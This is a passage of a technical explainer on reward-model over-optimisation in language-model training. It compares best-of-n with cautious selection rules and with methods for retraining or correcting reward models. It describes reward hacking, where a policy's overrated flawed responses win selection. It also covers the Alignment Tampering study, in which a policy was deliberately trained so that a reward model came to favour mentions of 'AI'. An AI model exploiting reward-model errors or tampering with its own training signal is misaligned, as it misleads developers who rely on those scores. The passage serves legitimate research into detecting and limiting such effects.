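$$\text{regret} \lesssim \sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2} + \beta\, C^* + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

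The term $\beta C^*$ is the loss from passing over good responses, and $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ is the loss from returning overrated ones. The bound doesn't depend on $N$, provided $N$ is at least about $(1/\beta)\log\big(1/(\beta\varepsilon^2)\big)$. True reward can still fall as $N$ grows if it starts above the level the bound guarantees, but it can't fall below that level.

The guarantee requires many candidates. In the earlier example with $C^* = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best $\beta$ is about 0.003, which requires roughly 5,000 candidates, ignoring constants. The bound for best-of-n was lowest at about 159 candidates.

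### Results against best-of-n

Huang and colleagues sampled about 20,000 responses per prompt and compared results at the best $\beta$ with those from best-of-8,192. The table shows the relative change in accuracy over a single response for Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model. The MMLU results cover only college mathematics and chemistry questions.

| Reward model | GSM8K: pessimism / best-of-n | MMLU | MATH |
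|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9% / −5.6% | −0.7% / −5.6% | 3.4% / 3.3% |
| Gemma-based, 2 billion | 5.6% / 4.1% | 14.3% / 7.6% | 18.4% / 15.4% |
| Llama-based, 3 billion | 12.0% / 12.1% | 24.5% / 25.4% | 41.5% / 41.7% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 12.4% / 13.1% | 21.1% / 16.2% | 26.7% / 21.7% |

The standard errors are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other tasks, so the only clear difference is on GSM8K with the OpenAssistant reward model. That difference was larger with Mistral-7B as the policy, where pessimism gained 4.2% and best-of-n lost 12.1%.

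With ArmoRM, however, best-of-n raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy by 63.7%, while pessimism raised it by only 53.2%. Since a small enough $\beta$ makes the rule behave like best-of-n, the tested values of $\beta$ were probably too large for this reward model.

The comparison also favours pessimism because Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ but not $n$. They report that best-of-n with a well-tuned $n$ does about as well, as their theory predicts when answers are either right or wrong. The experiments are therefore good evidence that pessimism prevents the harm from a needlessly large $n$, but not that it gives better answers than best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$.

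Hsu and colleagues compared these rules using up to 1,024 candidates. True reward typically rose and then fell with best-of-n and soft best-of-n. With pessimism, it levelled off early but did not fall. Their rule, Best-of-Tails, moves between exponential and linear weights for each prompt, depending on how the highest scores are spread. It reached higher true rewards than pessimism, also without a later fall.

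Their formula for pessimism leaves out Huang and colleagues' cutoff, so a response's weight is proportional to its score. Responses A to E would then have a 33%, 27%, 23%, 13% and 3% chance of being chosen, whatever the setting. If the experiments used this formula, that would help explain why pessimism levelled off so early. Best-of-Tails also needs a fair number of candidates, because its estimate of the spread can be noisy with fewer than 50.

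### Choosing at random from the top share

Sriraman and Block propose a much simpler rule, which is to sample $N$ responses, keep the $\lceil N/M \rceil$ with the highest scores, and return one of those at random. With $N = 64$ and $M = 16$, the rule picks one of the top four.

The selection rule comes from maximising the average score minus a penalty for giving any response more than $M$ times its probability under the original policy. The penalty is large enough that the best policy never exceeds this limit. That policy makes every response in the top $1/M$ of scores $M$ times as likely as before and drops the rest.

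Their guarantee for the win rate is

$$\text{win-rate regret} \lesssim \mathcal{E}_M + M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

The harm from wrongly ranked pairs now grows with $M$ instead of $N$, so adding candidates can't worsen the bound. If the win rate compares responses with those of a different policy, such as a strong commercial model, the last term grows to $\sqrt{M/N}$ and the rule may need many more samples.

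In HedgeTune's toy example, choosing from the top seventh of a very large sample would give an average true reward of 0.80, compared with best-of-n's peak of 0.68. Best-of-n does worse because it often returns a poor response from lower in the ranking or an overrated one from the very top.

Sriraman and Block criticize InferenceTimePessimism because its linear weights depend on the size of the scores, not only on their order. Squaring the scores of A to E would not change how best-of-n or the top-share rule behaves, but with $\beta = 0.2$, InferenceTimePessimism would return A 62% of the time instead of 50%. Preference training mainly teaches a reward model to rank responses correctly, so the exact gaps between scores may mean little. Sriraman and Block prove that InferenceTimePessimism's win-rate regret can be any number of times larger than their rule's, even with the best $\beta$.

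Sriraman and Block's proof uses specially constructed cases, and they report no experiments. The proof also doesn't affect Huang and colleagues' guarantee, which concerns average true reward. The stronger practical argument for the top-share rule is that it is simpler, with no need for a normalising constant or rejection sampling. Sriraman and Block still expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where performance at very large $N$ isn't a concern.

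### Score-weighted voting

When different responses can reach the same final answer, a developer can add up the scores behind each answer and return the answer with the highest total. Suppose response A gives the answer 12, responses B, C and D give 15, and E gives 20. If the totals are 1.0 for 12, 1.9 for 15 and 0.1 for 20, this rule returns 15, whereas best-of-n would return 12.

As the number of candidates grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability times its average score, so a rare overrated answer can't win merely because the policy eventually produces it. Weighted voting can also correct a plain majority vote. If 30% of solutions reach the right answer with an average score of 0.8, and 45% reach the same wrong answer with an average score of 0.5, the right answer wins by 0.24 to 0.225.

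In a weighted vote, a right answer that appears in 1% of solutions will almost always lose to a common wrong one, even if its score is perfect and best-of-n could have found it. Weighted voting also needs positive scores with a meaningful zero, such as estimated probabilities of correctness. Adding 10 to every score from a Bradley-Terry model would leave best-of-n unchanged but turn the weighted vote into something close to a plain majority vote. Voting also doesn't work for essays or ordinary conversation, where responses rarely match.

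### Soft selection in robot control

Khattar and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on their simulated robot, with 75 candidate actions at each decision and the same three scoring errors. They tried four values of $\lambda$, from 0.5 to 16, after dividing the scores by their typical spread. Each figure below comes from 600 episodes, and the soft column uses the value of $\lambda$ they highlight for each error:

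| Scoring error | Safe completion: best-of-75 / soft | Episodes with a violation: best-of-75 / soft |
|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak ($\lambda = 16$) | 48.7% / 53.0% | 7.8% / 5.2% |
| Arm too responsive ($\lambda = 8$) | 47.8% / 52.2% | 9.5% / 7.2% |
| Misplaced objects ($\lambda = 2$) | 44.5% / 45.8% | 9.8% / 8.2% |

Without selection, the figures were 43.8% and 10.3%. Soft selection seems to have helped with both errors in the arm's response. However, each safe-completion figure has a standard error of about 2 points, and picking the best of four settings makes the gains look larger than they are. No value of $\lambda$ was best for every error and both outcomes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, most of the benefit of selection disappeared.

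Khattar and colleagues also refitted the relative weights of the safety and progress scores, using an accurate simulator as the source of true reward. On the hardest tasks near people, when the simulated arm was too responsive, soft selection completed 43 of 50 episodes safely with the new weights, compared with 34 with the original weights. Violations fell from 6 episodes to 2. Across 57 cases they hadn't used for fitting, however, the new weights helped only slightly when the simulated arm was too responsive. When it was too weak, they led to fewer safe completions and more violations.

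### Costs of each rule

The reward model with one overrated worthless response in 1,000 allows a direct comparison. The table gives approximate results with each rule close to its best setting:

| Rule | Setting | Candidates | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $n = 31$ | 31 | 0.94 |
| Soft best-of-n | $\lambda = 32$ | Thousands | 0.94 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | $\beta = 0.003$ | Thousands | 0.95 |
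| Random choice from the top share | Top 5% | Thousands | 0.96 |

Best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ does almost as well with far fewer samples. The top-share rule can also work with about 100 candidates, reaching a true reward of about 0.95. The other rules mainly help when a developer has already sampled many candidates or expects the number to change, because their settings can stay the same.

Choosing each rule's setting still requires true labels. For example, selecting from the top 0.1% instead of the top 5% would return almost only worthless responses. The rules also protect only against rare errors. If 1 in 10 responses were worthless and overrated, as might happen after a change of policy, the top 5% would contain only these responses.

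Cautious selection rules also miss some good answers. If only one of 64 responses is correct and the reward model ranks it first, best-of-64 always returns it, but a random choice from the top four returns it a quarter of the time. This loss is greatest on hard problems, where correct responses are rare. On easier problems, the other top responses are often correct too.

### Use as filters

The top-share rule is the easiest to use as a filter. For each prompt, the developer keeps all the responses in the top $1/M$, which gives more varied training data than keeping only the highest-scoring one. In one round of filtering, no response becomes more than $M$ times as common among the responses to that prompt, but these limits multiply over repeated rounds.

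InferenceTimePessimism can work as a filter if the developer keeps every response that passes rejection sampling. With the five example responses, that would be 40% of the samples. The developer could also train on all the responses and count each one according to its weight. Soft best-of-n can also be used to sample one or more training responses per prompt. When the right answer is unknown, weighted voting can be used to choose a likely one, and the filter then keeps only the solutions that reach it. The Qwen team did something similar with synthetic mathematics problems.

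The experiments by Schweisthal, Huang, Hsu and their colleagues all tested re-ranking, so they are only indirect evidence about filtering. A setting that works for re-ranking may be too greedy for a filter, because a filter's errors carry over into the next policy. Training small models on differently filtered data and comparing their true reward would be a safer way to choose the setting. Like keeping the top response per prompt, these rules retain most prompts that have no good response, so a filter needs a separate way to drop those prompts.

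## Retraining the reward model on new responses

Cautious selection rules help when a reward model overrates a few rare responses. If a new policy makes such responses common, the reward model itself has to change. The most direct way to do this is renewal:

1. Sample responses from the current policy.
2. Collect labels for them from people or a reliable checker.
3. Retrain the reward model on the new labels, usually together with the old ones.
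4. Use it for selection or training, and start again once the policy has changed.

### Weekly preference data for Llama 2

Meta retrained the reward models for its Llama 2 chat models on new responses (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses to it and chose the better one. Their labels arrived in weekly batches and totaled 1,418,091 comparisons.

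Before each round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of responses from its latest chat models. Meta said it did this because of distribution shift. Each new chat model wrote somewhat differently from the last, and a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if its training data include none of the new responses.

Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 in five rounds, using only rejection-sampling fine-tuning in the early ones. It sampled responses from the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and used the best reward model available at the time to pick one response per prompt. It then fine-tuned both that model and the smaller Llama 2 models on the selected responses.

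At first, each round used only samples from the round before. Although Meta had retrained the reward model, the third version of the language model was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, so Meta began to mix in the best samples from all previous rounds.

To check for over-optimisation, Touvron and colleagues also scored the chat models with a second reward model trained on public preference data. The two reward models' scores didn't diverge, and they suggest that retraining the reward model may have helped. But they didn't train a comparison policy with an outdated reward model, so this is only a plausible guess.

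Meta's own reward models still seem to have favoured Llama 2. They gave it a higher win rate against ChatGPT than GPT-4 did as a judge, although GPT-4 also preferred the final version more than 60% of the time. On a different set of prompts, the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT did about equally well in human evaluations, with judges preferring Llama 2 in 36% of comparisons and calling 31.5% a tie.

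### Renewing a proof verifier

Collecting human labels becomes slow and expensive when the responses are long mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) replaced most of this labeling with repeated checks by language models. Its verifier is a reward model that writes an analysis of a proof and then scores the proof 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).

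Mathematicians scored the first batch of proofs, and the researchers trained the verifier to match those scores. A verifier could learn to give a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors, so they also trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the reported errors were real. They then used the verifier's scores as the reward for training a proof generator. As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training data. The researchers labelled each new proof as follows:

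1. The verifier analyses the proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem, also several times, and a majority vote decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

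Repeated attempts let the verifier learn from errors it usually misses. If it detects a certain flaw in only one of ten attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that 64 attempts all miss it is 0.1%. If it detects the flaw once in 100 attempts, that chance is 53%. If it never detects the flaw, the response always gets the label 1, so retraining would reinforce the mistake.

In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but give no figures.

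The best evidence that the verifier is reliable comes from proofs heavily selected for high scores. For each hard competition problem, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and repeatedly refined the highest-scoring ones. Experts then graded the selected proofs. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the proofs for 11 of the 12 problems were completely correct, and the other had minor errors. Proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks, and for unsolved problems the model usually identified the real errors. So the verifier's highest scores were reliable on these problems, although the paper doesn't show how much worse a verifier that hadn't been retrained would have done.

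### Labelling the selected responses

Llama 2's annotators compared ordinary samples from two versions of the model, not the winners of rejection sampling. These labels address generator shift but provide little information about the extreme scores that selection tends to pick.

The reward model in the earlier example overrates one worthless response in 1,000, and these responses make up about 62 of every 1,000 winners of best-of-64. To find ten examples, a developer would need labels for about 10,000 ordinary samples but only about 160 winners. The policy has to write about 10,000 responses in either case, so labelling winners saves human work but not computing time.

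Labelling winners goes back at least to WebGPT, whose reward model learned partly from re-ranked answers.

For preference training, it makes sense to compare each winner with an ordinary response to the same prompt. If the winner scores 3 points higher but the annotator prefers the ordinary response, the pair has a strong effect on training, because the Bradley-Terry loss is 3.05 instead of the 0.05 it would be if the annotator agreed with the scores. Comparing two high-scoring responses is less informative when they are similar. When Llama 2's annotators saw a negligible difference between two responses, Meta's helpfulness reward model matched their choice only 54.7% of the time.

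The developer should also keep some pairs of ordinary responses in the training data so the reward model stays accurate on them. Correcting one flaw can leave responses with another at the top of the ranking, so a single round of labels may not be enough.

When selection favours a flaw, fine-tuning on the selected responses makes it more common in the next policy's samples. Labelling ordinary samples can reveal the flaw, but by then the policy has already learned it. Re-ranking alone doesn't change the policy, so the flaw stays as rare in new samples as it was in old ones.

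New labels can also introduce errors. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately trained a policy whose better responses to certain prompts tended to mention AI, while its worse ones didn't. GPT-4.1 then chose between pairs of the policy's responses. In 41% of the pairs, only the chosen response mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did.

When two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its choices scored the response with "AI" higher 77% of the time, and best-of-16 selection with that reward model raised the share of responses containing the word from 20% to 60%. Hahm and colleagues tried several existing remedies, including repeated rounds of training on new preferences, but none solved the problem without making the responses worse. Training on pairs of equally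 good responses that differ only in the use of "AI" would give the reward model the missing information, but a developer would first have to notice that the reward model favors the word.

### Training against the reward model's own winners

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use winners without labelling them. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to be pessimistic about whatever it would select. It looks for the reward model $r$ that minimises

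$$V_r(\pi_{n,r}) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,L(r).$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that $r$ gives to a policy's responses, $\pi_{n,r}$ is best-of-n selection using $r$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy. $L(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the original preference pairs. Each training step samples $n$ responses to a prompt, picks the one that $r$ currently scores highest, and lowers its score relative to a reference response. The last term penalizes changes that make $r$ fit the human preferences less well, and a larger $\beta$ increases the penalty.

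Suppose a worthless response scores 5 while ordinary ones score about 2, and the preference data contain nothing like it. Lowering its score barely affects the loss on those data, so training can lower it until the response no longer scores highest. If the response were excellent and resembled many that annotators had preferred, lowering its score would increase the loss. But lowering the score of an excellent response unlike anything in the data would also barely affect the loss, so PET may underrate it.

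Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the reward model that solves this problem exactly. Take any other best-of-n rule that uses the same policy and the same $n$ but a different reward model. With high probability, its average true reward exceeds that of the PET rule by at most an amount proportional to

$$\frac{(1+e^R)^2\,(C_D^2+1)}{\sqrt N},$$

where $N$ is the number of preference pairs and scores range from $-R$ to $R$. $C_D$ measures how well the preference data constrain the scores of the other rule's winners, and the guarantee says nothing if it is infinite. The proof also assumes that the network could represent the true reward exactly. With $R = 3$, the first factor is already about 445, so the result is more useful for explaining the method than for predicting its accuracy.

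In the experiments, a 1-billion-parameter policy summarised Reddit posts, and a larger language model compared its summaries with human-written ones. The unselected policy won 25.6% of comparisons. The table shows the win rates after selection:

| Candidates | Ordinary reward model | PET |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

PET did better than the ordinary reward model at every $n$, but this isn't evidence that it prevented over-optimisation in re-ranking. The ordinary model's results never declined, and the gap was smallest with 128 candidates. PET apparently improved the ranking in some more general way.

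Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model won 7.2% of comparisons, while the one trained with PET won 40.8%. Adding the penalty raised the ordinary reward model's policy to 40.2%. PET therefore protected the policy about as well as the KL penalty did, even though the policy trained with PET moved much further from its starting point.

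### Looking up similar solutions

A process reward model (PRM) can also consult relevant examples when it scores a solution. Zhu and colleagues, who distinguished unfamiliar questions from unfamiliar steps, built RetrievalPRM to deal with both. It works in two stages:

1. **Similar questions.** A language model converts every question in a database into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system finds the questions whose vectors are closest to the new one's and puts them in the PRM's prompt with their graded solutions.
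2. **Similar steps.** From the solutions to the most similar questions, the system then retrieves steps that resemble the one the PRM has to judge.

Searching for steps only among similar questions avoids misleading matches, such as between a step where $p$ is a prime number and one where it is a probability. The prompt also includes an instruction for the PRM to ignore examples that don't help.

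The next table gives RetrievalPRM's F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 |
| Similar questions and steps | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 |

The largest gain was on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues trained the PRM on PRM800K, whose problems come from MATH, but their database also included solutions to GSM8K problems. So the examples may have helped most where the database covered problems that the training data did not.

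RetrievalPRM also scored 9.3 points higher on average than the best open PRM in the comparison. But it led by 3.4 points even without retrieved examples, so retrieval accounts for only about two-thirds of the difference. Accuracy fell slightly when the PRM was given three similar questions instead of two, perhaps because the third was less relevant or the prompt became too long.

These experiments tested error detection, not best-of-n re-ranking or data filtering. The retrieved solutions also came from older models, so they may not resemble the reasoning of a new policy. A developer could add graded solutions from that policy to the database without retraining the PRM, which is probably the method's main practical advantage when the generator changes.

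### Reweighting old labels

Importance weighting reuses old labels by giving more weight to the pairs that the new policy would be more likely to write. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r \mid x)}.$$

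If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write the chosen response and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets six times the weight in training. With unlimited data, this weighting gives the reward model that best fits the new policy's responses. The weighting matters most when the reward model is too simple to fit every response well.

The weights can vary enormously for long responses. If the new policy makes every token 10% more likely, a pair of 100-token responses gets a weight of about 190 million. The error bound in the paper grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires roughly 100 times as many labels. To keep training stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001. This turns 190 million into 1.02, so the correction almost disappears.

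Their summarisation experiment used a larger reward model both to provide the preference labels and to judge the results. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning, retrained the reward model with importance weights, and continued training the policy. They also changed the KL penalty at each stage, so that it measured distance from the latest policy instead of the original one:

| Training method | Win rate against reference summaries |
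|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| New KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
| New KL reference and two reward models | 68.6% |
| New KL reference and three reward models | 71.7% |

About two-thirds of the 12-point improvement came from changing the KL reference, which doesn't involve the reward model. Each result comes from a single run, and in a related test the standard deviation between runs was 2 to 3 points. The comparison also didn't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so the remaining gain may not come from the weighting.

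The method requires the old policy's probability for every labelled response, which developers seldom have for a public dataset. In *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated probability ratios with a classifier that distinguishes responses from two sources. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers from each source and gives a response an 80% chance of coming from the target source, the response's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. They used these weights to train policies, but a developer could adapt this approach to reward models.

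Importance weighting could in principle correct for selection shift too, with the multiplier $nF^{n-1}$ as the weight, but most of the labels would then get almost no weight. For best-of-64, 10,000 labelled samples would be equivalent to about 310 labelled winners. Weighting also cannot add information about a flaw that never appears in the old data.

### Averaging reward models

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) combines several reward models into one by averaging their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained network on the same preference data, but with different data orders and settings. Scoring a response with the averaged model takes no more computation than with any single reward model, whereas an ordinary ensemble requires running every model.

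Averaging the models' parameters works here because their shared pretraining keeps them close enough together after fine-tuning that a model interpolated between two of them is usually at least as accurate as the two are on average. Averaging unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. The researchers also found that averaging reduces the effect of wrong labels, because each model memorises these labels differently and the average mostly preserves what all the models learned.

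In a summarisation experiment, a policy trained by reinforcement learning with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to an automatic stand-in for human preference. The policies' scores from a separate reward model still rose and then fell, but averaging up to ten reward models delayed the fall and raised the peak.

Like ensembling, weight averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the models share, which may explain why it was among the remedies that failed in Hahm and colleagues' experiments.

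### Labels and lasting value

The methods differ in how many labels they need and in which shift they address:

| Method | New labels | When it becomes outdated | Generator shift | Selection shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal with ordinary samples | Every round | When the policy changes | Yes | Only after the policy learns the flaw |
| Renewal with winners | Every round, but fewer per flaw found | When the policy changes or $n$ grows | Yes | Yes |
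| Automatic proof labels | Mostly at the start | When the verifier can no longer find the generator's errors | Yes | Yes, if they include high-scoring proofs |
| PET | None | When the policy changes or $n$ grows | No | Yes |
| RetrievalPRM | None, or a few for the database | When the database lacks similar solutions | Partly | Not directly |
| Importance weighting | None | With every change to the policy | Partly | In theory |
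| Weight averaging | None | Gradually, as the policy moves away from the data | Partly | Partly |

Only retraining on newly labelled responses provides new information about true reward. Methods that need no new labels make better or more cautious use of existing information, but they can't show whether an unfamiliar response is good. They may still be useful between rounds of labelling. For example, a developer could use PET to lower the scores of suspicious top-ranked responses immediately, then have people label some of them to find out which deserved the lower scores.

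A reward model used only to re-rank a fixed policy's answers can stay useful for a long time if the prompts and $n$ remain similar. Repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning makes it outdated much sooner, because every round changes the policy.

Retraining also changes the scores. The new reward model may add different constants to the scores for each prompt or spread them more widely, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 that used to keep the best 20% of responses may now keep half. The developer then has to choose the threshold, $n$ and any penalty weight again.
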